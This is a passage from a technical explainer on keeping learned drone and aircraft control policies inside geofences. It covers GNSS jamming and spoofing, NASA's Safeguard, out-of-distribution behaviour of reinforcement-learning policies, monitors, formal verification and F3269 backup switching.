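| Position older than the software assumes | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Speed underestimated | 0.5 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Fence rotated by a heading error at take-off | 2°, 200 m away | 7 m |
| Fence and drone in slightly different coordinate systems | 1 m | 1 m |

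Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers often combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. The error from a wrong coordinate system or an unnoticed delay does not average out over a flight, so the margin has to include it in full if nobody can correct it.

### Faults that reach the policy and the monitor together

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver usually loses its position or reports poor quality, so software can detect the problem. Spoofing is harder to detect because an attacker's counterfeit signals make the receiver report a false position that looks normal.

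Suppose a drone hovers at x = 40 m, 10 m inside the fence at x = 50 m, and its policy receives the difference between its satellite-derived position and its target. A spoofer gradually shifts the reported x until it is 15 m less than the true x. The policy corrects the apparent error by flying outwards until the reported x is 40 m again. The drone is now at x = 55 m, but a monitor using the same receiver still computes h = 10. A policy that holds position by visually tracking an object on the ground would have kept the drone in place, although the monitor's value of h would still be wrong.

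Comparing satellite position with inertial sensors catches sudden jumps, but a spoofer who shifts the position slowly can avoid detection. A false signal that moves the position by 0.5 m/s has shifted it only 1 m after 2 s, well within a receiver's ordinary error. After 10 s the shift is 5 m, but an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² would produce the same disagreement over the same 10 s.

Many drones have no independent check. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, notes that most geofences on commercial drones rely on satellite navigation alone, and that they typically run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot. A software crash can then disable the autopilot and the geofence together. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, classifies breaches as potentially catastrophic and cites a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona as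 a failure to keep an aircraft inside its boundary.

A second satellite receiver helps if the first one fails, but a jammer or spoofer can affect both. Using different frequencies helps to some extent, though a receiver with two bands may still depend on one of them to start. GPS World's *oneNav L5-direct navigates through GPS interference in field trial* describes a drone carrying two receivers, with one interference source on board and two on the ground. One receiver could use both the L1 and L5 bands but had to find the satellites on L1 first. The other, the product on trial, used only L5.

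Adding a different kind of position source gives stronger protection. Inside GNSS describes a small-drone test bed for navigation using cameras, radio signals transmitted for other purposes, and variations in the Earth's magnetic field. The added source has to be accurate enough for the margin, and the policy must not depend on it in the same way the monitor does.

### NASA's Safeguard

Safeguard is a geofencing device that NASA built to work separately from a drone's autopilot. Young and colleagues designed it as a simple, thoroughly checked form of run-time assurance. Before flight, the operator loads one region to stay in, any number of regions to stay out of, and a few numbers describing how the aircraft moves. Safeguard then monitors the drone's position using GPS and a second system, which in the prototype was Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground that works without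 GPS.

Each region has a hard boundary, which the aircraft must never cross. The software calculates ε, the furthest the aircraft could travel after its flight is terminated, and places a terminate boundary that far inside the hard boundary. The warning boundary is further in, at a distance of ρε from the hard boundary, where the operator chooses a ρ greater than 1. Both move further in as the aircraft speeds up. A drone that loses power 30 m up takes about 2.5 s to fall, so without drag or wind it travels about 5 m sideways if it was flying at 2 m/s, and 15 m if it was flying at 6 m/s.

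Two methods determine whether the aircraft is inside a region. *Ray casting* draws a line outwards from the aircraft's position and counts the edges it crosses. If the count is odd, the aircraft is inside. The *winding number* is the number of times the boundary goes around the position. The team used mathematical proof software to verify the boundary checks, which exposed awkward shapes that ordinary testing could have missed. They also applied the data-quality standards for airliner navigation to the fence coordinates, since even a correct algorithm can give the wrong result if a corner is misplaced.

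Safeguard has two outputs. The warning output usually goes to the autopilot, which can still turn the aircraft back. The terminate output goes to a separate mechanism that can cut motor power or open a parachute, so it doesn't depend on the autopilot.

In one series of flights, the team left Safeguard disconnected from the drone's other systems and flew across the boundary repeatedly. Safeguard produced no false alarms and no missed detections. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 m/s towards a prohibited road junction. The autopilot stopped and backed away after each warning, three times in all. The team then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning. Safeguard triggered its terminate output, and the drone landed before reaching the zone. To protect the drone, that output commanded a landing instead of cutting the power, so the test still relied on a working flight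 controller.

Geuther and colleagues tested real power cuts. Their version compared two GPS sources and terminated the flight if either failed or they disagreed too much. To place the terminate boundary, it started with the predicted fall, assuming the drone might accelerate outwards during a 0.55 s time step. It then added the navigation error, a landing buffer and a small allowance at the boundary's edges.

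The campaign comprised 48 flights over 4 hours, two of which ended in deliberate power cuts to the drone. In the first of these, the drone unexpectedly surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight, then entered an emergency landing mode and drifted downwind towards the fence. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control. The drone travelled about 18 m sideways as it fell, 6 m further than a simple calculation that ignored wind had predicted, but stayed inside the fence. After a second drone also travelled further than predicted, the team proposed a 10 m landing buffer for wind. The first power cut is strong evidence for keeping Safeguard independent of the autopilot, because the failure was real and the autopilot was contributing to it.

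Commercial devices use a similar layout. Thales' *ScaleFlyt Geocaging* describes a 37 g add-on with its own GPS receiver and a connection to a termination system that is independent of the flight controller. The separate receiver protects against a failure of the drone's receiver, but jamming or spoofing could still affect both.

### NASA's tests of a wider safety monitor

NASA later combined Safeguard with other monitors on an eight-rotor drone, as Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. The monitors ran separately from the autopilot and tracked the battery, motors, radio link, satellite navigation and distance to obstacles. In 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done. In another 54, it could command the autopilot to hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately.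 If several hazards occurred at once, it chose the most urgent response, and landing immediately took priority over the other two.

The navigation monitor checked the number of satellites and an estimate of horizontal uncertainty based on their positions in the sky. The warning thresholds were 8 satellites and 5 m, and the failure thresholds, which called for an immediate landing, were 6 satellites and 10 m. These checks can detect many cases of jamming or blocked signals, but they can miss spoofing because a spoofer can simulate plenty of well-spaced satellites.

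In one of the two flights described in detail, the system ordered two hovers near virtual buildings, then a flight to a landing point and an immediate landing over virtual crowds. The pilot took over after each response and resumed the route. Neither flight included a loss of satellite navigation. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that virtual hazards did not fully validate the system, and that a complete version would need a separate, trusted controller in case the autopilot could no longer fly the aircraft. Both these tests and the earlier Safeguard tests used conventional autopilots. They show that a separate monitor can detect a boundary and trigger a response, but not how well a drone recovers from the fast, tilted flight of a learned policy.

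### When position is lost or doubtful

The mildest response is to widen the margin as the uncertainty grows. If ε(t) is the current bound on position error, the monitor requires

$$h(\hat p) - \varepsilon(t) \ge 0,$$

where p̂ is the estimated position. For a moving drone, the braking distance comes off as well. This works for brief gaps in the satellite signal, but eventually the margin fills the whole field.

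Hovering gives the satellite signal time to return, but the drone needs some measurement of its motion to stay in place. In NASA's later tests, the autopilot could accept a landing command in any state, but a hover command only if it reported healthy navigation and velocity. An aeroplane has to circle instead, and without a position measurement it can't correct for wind.

Landing can also take the drone over the fence. During the emergency on the first power-cut flight, the drone was descending at about 2.5 m/s and drifting at 4.5 m/s. At those rates, it would drift 54 m during a 12 s descent from 30 m. With the power cut, it fell uncontrolled but drifted only 18 m. Cutting the power can therefore protect the boundary better than landing, provided nobody is underneath.

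To see how much time these choices leave, suppose a drone is hovering 30 m inside the fence and 30 m above the ground when jamming cuts off satellite positioning. From then on, the drone uses only inertial sensors to hold its position. Assume an initial error of up to 3 m and a constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² towards the fence, which a tilt error of about 0.6° would cause. The possible position error after t seconds is then

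$$\varepsilon(t) = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)t^2.$$

| Time without satellites | Possible position error | Margin needed to fly at the fence at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 m | 30 m |
| 5 s | 4.3 m | 33 m |
| 10 s | 8 m | 38 m |
| 20 s | 23 m | 57 m |
| 23 s | 29 m | 65 m |

The last column also includes the growing speed error, which lengthens the braking distance. After about 17 s, the margin exceeds 50 m, which leaves no room in a 100 m wide field to fly straight at either long side at 15 m/s.

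The hovering drone needs no braking distance, so the whole 30 m margin is available to absorb drift. It could still drift to the fence in just over 23 s while its own position estimate shows no movement. A descent at 2.5 m/s takes 12 s, so it has to begin within about 11 s of losing the signal. A drone flying toward the fence at 15 m/s when it loses the signal has only 3 m left for drift, because delay and braking use the other 27 m.

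Inertial position error grows with the square of time, so reducing the acceleration error tenfold only extends the time it takes to reach 27 m from 23 s to about 73 s. A camera that tracks the ground could do better. With an assumed drift of 1% of distance travelled, the aircraft could fly 2.7 km, or three minutes at 15 m/s, before the error reached 27 m, as long as the camera can see enough detail to track.

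## Finding out how the policy behaves outside its training range

An engineer with a fence and a trustworthy position estimate knows where the aircraft is and where it must stay, but also needs to know what the policy will do near the fence. That behavior determines how often a safeguard will have to act, and the aircraft's speed and bank angle when it does.

Few teams publish what went wrong when they moved a policy from simulation to flight. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) give one of the fullest accounts in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a policy to steer a 2.9 kg aeroplane towards another drone using one forward-facing camera, then tested it in real flight.

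### Listing what training covered

The first step is to list every input the policy receives, every condition that ended a training episode and every penalty. For each input, it helps to record the values at the start of episodes, the values the simulator allowed, and the values that occurred once the policy had learned to fly, because these can differ a lot. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, started episodes with up to 40° of bank but did not limit the bank angle after that. The interceptor's simulator allowed an angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) of up to 60°, but a penalty discouraged large angles, and in a sample simulated flight the aircraft stayed within 10°. Logging a few thousand flights by the finished policy shows which states it has experience of.

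The next step is to compare the list with the deployment conditions. The table does this for the interceptor at an imaginary test site with a fence 300 m from the centre, a ceiling of 120 m and a speed limit of 25 m/s.

| Quantity | In training | At the test site | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Episode ended below 10 m or above 1,000 m | Ceiling at 120 m | No reason to stop at 120 m |
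| Horizontal position | Episode ended 1,000 m out | Fence at 300 m | No reason to stop at 300 m |
| Airspeed | No penalty; 21–33 m/s in a sample flight | Limit of 25 m/s | Ordinary flying breaks the limit |
| Target speed | Up to 12 m/s along each axis | 20 m/s | Partly outside the training range |
| Rate of incoming data | 40–50 updates a second | 10–20, as on the team's early flights | Outside the training range |
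| Time since the camera last detected the target | Episode ended after 4 s | No automatic end | Outside the training range after 4 s |

In the first two rows, the whole site lies inside the training range, so the policy should fly competently there. But it will fly just as competently at 400 m, so its competence doesn't assure that it will stay within the limits.

### Four ways to cross a limit

A policy may cross a limit because its inputs contain no information about that limit, as in flight B. The interceptor's policy receives 38 numbers, sampled at three moments, and none of them is the interceptor's height or map position. Ending episodes at 1,000 m therefore could not teach the policy to recognise that boundary. An engineer can test for this by moving a simulated flight and its target 100 m in each direction and checking whether the commands change.

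The interceptor's policy may also follow a target across a fence, because it earned reward in training for closing on its target and keeping it in view. On one real flight, the detector locked onto a bird or another aircraft, and the policy chased it as it would have chased the intended target. An engineer can place simulated targets beyond the fence to see how far the policy would chase them.

Commands can also become wrong when an input exceeds anything the policy met in training. Suppose a tiny network receives the distance e to its target, in metres, and commands a speed v towards it:

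$$v = \max(0, e) - 1.1\,\max(0, e - 6)$$

The designer wanted 1 m/s of speed for each metre of distance, capped at 6 m/s, and trained the network on distances up to 10 m.

| Distance to target | Speed the designer wanted | Speed the network commands |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 10 m | 6 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| 40 m | 6 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 66 m | 6 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 80 m | 6 m/s | −1.4 m/s |

At 10 m, the error is small enough to remain uncorrected after training. Beyond 6 m, the commanded speed towards the target falls by 0.1 m/s with every extra metre. At 80 m, the drone flies away from its target, and it speeds up as the distance grows. If it follows its commands exactly, it goes from 80 m to 100 m in about 9 s.

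Many networks use functions such as tanh, which level off for large inputs. This limits the output, but one large input can then leave the others with little effect. For example, a policy might command an acceleration of 5 tanh(e/4 − s/2) m/s², where e is the distance to the target in metres and s is the speed towards it in m/s. Starting 10 m away, the drone reaches just under 4 m/s before the command turns to braking. Starting 80 m away, it reaches nearly 20 m/s because the distance term dominates for longer. Bøhn and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their aircraft, which settled slightly off its commanded attitude in real flight. The policy received a running sum of past errors that it could have used to remove the offset, but larger errors in flight may have pushed the network into a range where that input had little effect.

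Wrong inputs can have the same effect even when the aircraft is in an ordinary state. In two of eight real flights against a moving virtual target, the interceptor steered away and the team aborted the attempt. Van Hamersveld and colleagues think the software that estimated the target's position probably placed it much farther away than any target in training. They also saw erratic flying in simulation when long starting distances made that estimate unstable.

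Finally, an override can return control to the policy in a state that never occurred in training. An early version of the interceptor's policy took the time since the start of the engagement as an input. This time was always short in training, but in flight the software kept running while a pilot switched the policy's control on and off. The input rose far above its training range, and the policy flew unpredictably. Training episodes had also ended once the aircraft passed through a virtual target. In real flight the aircraft continued past that point, and the policy manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view.

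A safeguard can create the same problem through the policy's memory. The running sum in Bøhn and colleagues' controller is

$$I_t = 0.99\,I_{t-1} + e_t,$$

updated 50 times a second. If the policy removes a 40° bank error steadily over one second, the sum ends at about 730. If a safeguard instead holds the aircraft 40° away from the commanded bank for two seconds, the sum reaches about 2,500, and the policy receives that number when it regains control. The same issue arises with policies that receive their own previous command, because a safeguard may have replaced it. A test of an override therefore has to continue for several seconds after the policy takes over again. In some cases the policy never gets clear, and the drone stalls against the limit while the safeguard keeps correcting it.

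### Searching for the worst flight in simulation

After writing down the edges of the training range, an engineer can start simulated flights just inside, at and beyond each one. For Bøhn and colleagues' aircraft, that could mean starting at 30°, 40°, 50° and 60° of bank, then repeating the series at low and high airspeed. The smallest value the safety function h reaches during each flight matters more here than whether the policy completes its task, because a policy can recover perfectly from 60° of bank and still use 80 m of space doing so.

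Van Hamersveld and colleagues ran 14,256 simulated flights, comparing the policy with two conventional guidance rules while changing one condition at a time. The policy intercepted 83% of targets when the aircraft started behind them, as it mostly had in training, but only 47% when it approached at 45°. Against targets flying at 20 m/s, faster than most in training, the policy intercepted 70%, while a rule that pointed the aircraft at the target intercepted 92%. The policy did better than both rules in most other conditions, so a good average across all conditions would have hidden this weakness.

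Testers can also feed the policy false inputs and see what changes. The interceptor's rudder swung back and forth continually, in simulation and in flight. When the team supplied an artificially long range to the target, the swings grew, whatever the true range was. An artificially short range reduced them. This showed that the range input was responsible, though the team never established why the policy responded to it this way. Bøhn and colleagues varied one input at a time around level flight and found that their policy did not reduce its control movements at higher airspeed. A given movement has about twice the effect at 26 m/s as at 18 m/s, so fast flight deserves extra tests.

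Changing one thing at a time misses failures that need a combination. Suppose a breach happens only when the wind, the load and the delay are each in the worst tenth of their range. That is one case in 1,000, and 1,000 random flights have a 37% chance of missing it altogether. A *worst-case search* uses near misses to decide where to look next. It tries to solve

$$\min_{x_0,\,d}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(x(t)\big),$$

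where x₀ is the starting state, d stands for the disturbances (wind, delay, sensor error and so on) and T is the length of the flight. In the simplest version, software runs a few hundred random flights, keeps those with the lowest h, alters their conditions slightly and repeats. If it finds a negative value, the engineer has a specific flight to study. If it doesn't, a breach may still exist somewhere the search never went.

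All these tests depend on the simulator staying realistic outside the training range, where it is often least accurate. Bøhn and colleagues started most episodes in gentle flight because they trusted their aerodynamic model most there. A simulated recovery from a deep stall may reflect the stall model more than the aircraft's real behavior.

### Comparing flight data with simulation

A simulator can be misleading even in normal conditions. On Bøhn and colleagues' first flights, their 3.8 kg aeroplane oscillated so badly, especially in pitch, that they had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it in the air. This oscillation had not appeared in simulation. They first suspected that the simulator overestimated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulated pitch damping to a tenth and retraining helped only a little.

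The team traced the oscillation mainly to the delay between command and response. When they lengthened this delay in simulation, a policy trained with a 10 ms delay began to oscillate much as it had in flight. They then trained a new policy with a 100 ms delay, which they believed was far longer than the real one, and the oscillation almost disappeared in flight. The real aircraft also rolled left more slowly than right. The team traced this to a simulated propeller that twisted the aircraft more than the real one did, and a policy trained without that effect rolled more evenly in a brief test flight.

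Two comparisons separate errors in the aircraft model from errors in the policy. First, the engineer replays the commands recorded during a real flight in the simulator and checks whether the simulated aircraft moves as the real one did. Then the policy flies the simulator from the same starting state, and the engineer compares the whole flight with the real one. A small error in the replay can become a large one when the policy is flying, because each wrong movement changes the next command.

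Both comparisons require a record of the inputs the policy received. On one flight, the interceptor turned away about 70 m from a stationary virtual target. A bad position estimate could explain the turn, but the team had not logged the estimate, so they could not confirm this.

The fence margin has to cover any difference between expected and actual stopping or turning. A drone flying at 15 m/s needs 25 m to stop, instead of 22.5 m, if it brakes at 4.5 m/s² rather than the simulated 5 m/s². A persistent bank error changes an aeroplane's turn radius. At 18 m/s, the radius is 39 m instead of 33 m if the aircraft reaches only 40° of bank when the guidance system commands 45°.

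### Learned policies on the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned policies on a full-size jet were on the X-62A, a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It carries safety pilots who can disconnect the policy. In December 2022, policies trained in simulation to dogfight flew the aircraft for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and a separate Air Force Research Laboratory programme.

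In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The agency did not say what those differences were or how large they were. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, gives more detail in *Autonomy for the World*. During early flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing for a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to training. The company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety but gives no measurements.

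Shield AI presents this as a mismatch between simulation and flight, but the remedy suggests that the training objective was also incomplete. The company required its agents to win more than 90% of offensive matches in testing, and an agent can meet that target while closing at a speed a pilot would consider reckless. The flights had their own limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft and 1,000 ft of separation from other aircraft, and breaching either meant calling off the engagement.

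ACE moved on to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and no pilot had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could fly the jet in the tested engagements, but the software changed too often to treat the flights as repeated tests of one policy.

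Learned agents flew the X-62A again in autumn 2025 for Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America interviewed three participants. The developers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, then moved the best ones to more detailed simulators. Students watched the manoeuvres from a simulator cockpit before experiencing them in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights. The crew took back control when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded safety parameters.

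The agents mostly flew as the crew expected. But one agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down. The wide negative-g turn lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. A pilot wouldn't normally turn that way, but the agent may have done so often in training. Before attributing such a manoeuvre to a difference between simulation and flight, an engineer has to start the simulator from the same state and see whether the agent does it there too.

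Have Remy used monitoring algorithms to assess how closely an agent's flying matched its simulated performance, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). Engineers could also recreate observed behaviour in simulation and send an updated agent to the aircraft within hours. The company reports "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, and all three interviewees agreed that the method worked. Its announcement gives no figures for how closely flight matched simulation, and The Aviationist notes that it doesn't make clear whether the team repeatedly flew and retrained or went through the stages once.

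Later flights have added more tests but little published detail. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports that an agent on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, using an operational sensor. Defense and Munitions quotes a professor involved in tests on an L-29 jet trainer, who found that the system performed even better in flight than in simulation. Even a favourable difference needs an explanation, because the same simulator may overestimate performance in other respects. The public record on jets is thin, and the ACE and Have Remy accounts neither give a measured gap between simulation and flight nor describe a test in which someone added a fence after training.

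### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Software can compare each observation with those from training and flag any that look different. The simplest monitor stores a minimum and maximum for each input. It would have caught the interceptor's runaway clock and the 80 m position error.

A range check misses unusual combinations. In ordinary flight, an aeroplane that banks right also turns right, so the two measurements rise and fall together. A monitor can account for this with the *Mahalanobis distance*,

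$$D = \sqrt{(o-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (o-\mu)},$$

where o is the observation, μ is the average training observation and Σ records how much the inputs vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose bank and turn rate have a correlation of 0.95. If both are two standard deviations to the right, D is about 2. If the bank is two standard deviations to the right and the turn is two to the left, D is about 13, although each value is individually unremarkable.

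Other monitors predict the next observation from the current one and the policy's command, then measure the error. This can reveal a delay, a heavy load or a damaged wing even when each observation is within its normal range. Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and flag inputs for which their commands differ, although networks with similar training can all give the same wrong command.

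Two of the interceptor's real flights show how such a monitor could miss a problem or raise a false alarm. On one flight, the aircraft chased the wrong object, but the position estimate stayed consistent with a normal approach, so a monitor probably would not have raised an alarm. On the other, the estimated range jumped from 12 m to 54 m and the estimated uncertainty was high. A strict monitor might have stopped the policy, which went on to intercept the correct target.

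An unfamiliar state is therefore not necessarily unsafe. *RAPTOR*'s policy recovered from more than twice its highest training speed, and *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a simulated 0.7 kg drone, varied by only 10%, also flew a real drone of more than 7 kg. Bøhn and colleagues' policy flew well in strong gusts after the aircraft was repaired with a new wing and duct tape. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy intercepted real targets despite a simulator error, discovered after the flights, that had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality.

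The opposite error is more dangerous for a geofence. A monitor that checks only the policy's observations gives the same result for flights A and B, so only a separate check of the limit can tell them apart. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) takes that approach in simulation, supervising a learned controller against explicit design constraints as it flies between waypoints.

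False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At 50 observations a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises a false alarm every 200 s on average. Requiring ten flags in a row before raising an alarm removes most isolated false alarms but adds about 0.2 s to the delay that the fence margin has to cover.

### What formal verification can prove

Tests check individual flights, while *formal verification* uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a range, including those nobody thought to try. For the tiny network above, an engineer may want to prove that the drone never flies away from a target between 6 and 60 m away. In that range the formula simplifies to v = 6.6 − 0.1e. The lowest value of v is 0.6 m/s, at 60 m, so the statement is true. If the range is extended to 80 m, the statement is false, and the same calculation finds a distance at which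 the drone flies away from the target.

Real networks have too many such pieces to work through by hand. A quicker method calculates lower and upper bounds for each neuron and uses them to calculate bounds for the next layer. Between 6 and 60 m, the first term of the network lies between 6 and 60 and the second between 0 and 59.4, so the method only shows that v is at least −53.4 m/s. The bound is loose because the method ignores the fact that both terms grow together. Splitting the range into smaller intervals tightens the bound, but this proof succeeds only once they are less than 0.6 m wide, which takes more than 90 of them. That is easy with one input, but 90 intervals for each of *RAPTOR*'s 22 inputs would make about 10⁴³ combinations. Better methods avoid most of that splitting, but the computation they need still rises steeply with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

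In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. The proofs covered the networks' advisories but not the aircraft's resulting flight path.

Proving that an aircraft stays inside a fence also requires a model of its motion. Suppose the tiny network's drone starts between 8 and 10 m from its target. The network commands between 5.6 and 5.8 m/s, so 0.1 s later the drone is between 7.42 and 9.44 m away. The software repeats this calculation step by step. If none of the resulting ranges crosses the fence, no flight that starts between 8 and 10 m away will cross it during the period calculated. To extend the proof indefinitely, the engineer has to show that the aircraft eventually returns to a set of states the proof already covers, such as those in a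 loiter.

The calculated sets usually grow a little too large at each step, and eventually they may cross the fence even though no real flight would. This restricts such proofs to small problems and short flights. A standard test problem for these tools covers five seconds of flight, using a quadrotor model with twelve state variables and a network of just under 200 neurons. The interceptor's policy has 114 inputs and depends on a camera, an object detector and a position filter, which a complete proof would also have to model.

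A proof also applies only to the model it uses. Using a model with Bøhn and colleagues' original 10 ms delay, someone might have proved that the policy that barely stayed in the air would fly smoothly.

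## Switching to a backup controller or ending the flight

Engineers can fly a policy without proving that it will stay inside a fence, provided that something trustworthy takes over in time. The simplest form of run-time assurance is a switch between two controllers. The policy flies until a monitor finds that the aircraft is running out of room, and then a *backup controller*, a much simpler program that engineers have verified separately, brings it to a safe condition.

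### How control changes hands

For the drone approaching the fence at x = 50 m, the software might repeat these steps 50 times a second:

1. An input check discards sensor readings that are invalid or inconsistent with each other.
2. The policy turns its observation into a command.
3. The monitor uses the checked readings to work out whether the backup controller could still keep the drone inside the fence.
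4. If it could, the switch sends the policy's command to the motors. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.
5. Once the drone is well inside the fence again, the monitor may return control to the policy.

A drone's backup controller may just brake and hover, while an aeroplane's may enter a circling loiter. The switch always sends either the learned controller's command or the backup's, unchanged, unlike the safeguards in the next section, which blend or adjust commands.

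### What the F3269 standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM International sets out this arrangement in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021), usually called F3269-21. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. A *complex function* is any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a commercial autopilot whose source code nobody can inspect.

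F3269 uses two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and if it does, the safeguard has failed. The backup takes over at the inner one, called the trigger threshold. For a drone flying toward a fence at 15 m/s, the threshold lies about 30 m inside the fence. The backup may then bring the drone back across the threshold and return control to the policy. If it can't, or if the policy's commands remain unacceptable, the backup keeps control and holds the drone between the two boundaries.

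The designer also has to work out the states in which the safeguard works at all:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{backup},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Big)$$

A state belongs to this set only if at least one monitor can detect trouble there and at least one backup can deal with it. If a team has verified its monitor up to 20 m/s but its braking controller only up to 12 m/s, the set ends at 12 m/s. F3269 forbids relying on the safeguard outside the set, so the drone must not fly faster than 12 m/s, even if the policy handles higher speeds well.

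The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers, and detect failures in the safeguard's own parts. F3269 also warns against using a safeguard to make up for a badly designed policy.

The main text of F3269 requires the monitor and backup to be *assured*, which means that enough evidence of rigorous development exists. A safety assessment determines how much is enough. Engineers often say that the monitor and backup should be simpler than the policy, which is not quite the same requirement, but simplicity is the practical way to get that evidence. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a safeguard is generally easier to verify because its engineers can ignore the controller's performance goals. For a racing drone, for example, they only have to show that it can stop before the wall, whether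 or not it can win the race.

Monitors and backups aren't guaranteed to be easier to verify than the network they guard, and Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can define ones that are. Engineers almost certainly can for a drone that can hover over a rectangular field. An aeroplane in a narrow, windy region needs a wind estimate, a prediction of its turn and a loiter pattern that fits inside the region, and each needs its own evidence.

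### Three rules for when to switch

The easiest rule to check has the backup take over whenever the drone is within a fixed δ metres of the fence. A computed margin adjusts that distance to the drone's speed, using the earlier formula, which assumes the drone holds a steady speed during the 0.3 s delay and then brakes.

A forward simulation uses a model of the aircraft instead of a formula. At every step, the software predicts where one more policy command would take the aircraft, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. The command sent to the aircraft is

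$$u_k = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } h_I(\hat x_{k+1}) \ge 0,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here x̂ₖ₊₁ is the predicted state after the policy's next command. As before, h_I is zero or positive if the simulated escape respects every limit and ends in a known safe condition. The simulation has to start from the predicted state because, if the software checked only the present state, the policy's next command could leave the aircraft with no safe escape. The software therefore allows a policy command only if an escape will still exist afterwards. If the next check fails, the aircraft can use the escape that the previous check found.

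The table compares the rules for a drone that brakes at a tilt of 27°, which gives a deceleration of 5 m/s². The drone can change its tilt by 120° per second, and the forward simulation allows 0.1 s for sensing and deciding. All three rules include 3 m for position error.

| Motion towards the fence | Fixed distance | Computed margin | Forward simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, level | 44 m | 7 m | 7 m |
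| 15 m/s, level | 44 m | 30 m | 29 m |
| 15 m/s, already braking | 44 m | 30 m | 26 m |
| 15 m/s, tilted 45° towards the fence | 44 m | 30 m | 44 m |

In the last row, the drone is accelerating outwards when the backup takes over. It needs 0.6 s to swing from a 45° forward tilt to a 27° backward tilt, and by then it is flying at about 17 m/s. The formula leaves out that swing, which the simulation includes, so a drone using the formula's margin would stop about 11 m beyond the fence, even with a perfect position fix. An engineer could change the formula to allow for the worst tilt, but the backup would then interrupt level flight much too early.

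The fixed distance must always cover the worst row, so it leaves a strip of only 112 by 12 m on the earlier 200 by 100 m field.

Forward simulation also lets the software consider several escape manoeuvres. Suppose the earlier aeroplane, with a turn radius of 64 m, approaches a wall at 45°. It needs 19 m of room to turn away from the wall, but 109 m to turn the other way. If the only backup is a left turn and the shorter escape is to the right, the backup has to take over 90 m farther from the wall than necessary. With both turns available, the policy can keep control as long as at least one of them would still work after its next command. F3269 requires a priority scheme when there is more than one backup, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk.

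Simulating a simple model takes little computation. Five seconds of flight in steps of 0.01 s takes 500 calculations, or 25,000 a second at 50 checks a second. Repeating the simulation for several winds and loads multiplies that number, but is worthwhile because a switch at the last moment leaves no margin if the escape goes slightly worse than predicted.

### Learning when to switch

A computer can also learn the switching rule. In a 2020 study of a simulated six-rotor drone with a parachute, Lazarus and colleagues left the flight controller unchanged and trained only the switch, which chose at each step whether to continue the flight or deploy the parachute.

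The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but the switch used only nine numbers: three distances to the edge of the permitted box, three speeds, two wind components and a marker for whether the parachute was already out. To score each choice, it multiplied each number by a learned weight and added the results, then picked the choice with the higher score. The team avoided a deep network because the switch itself had to be easy to verify.

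Training failed at first because learning algorithms usually explore by trying random actions. If a switch deploys the parachute at random in 1% of steps, fewer than one flight in 100 gets through 500 steps without deploying it. The early switches deployed it on every flight, so their training included no completed missions. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by training the switch first on flights that used a fixed-distance rule, then on its own flights.

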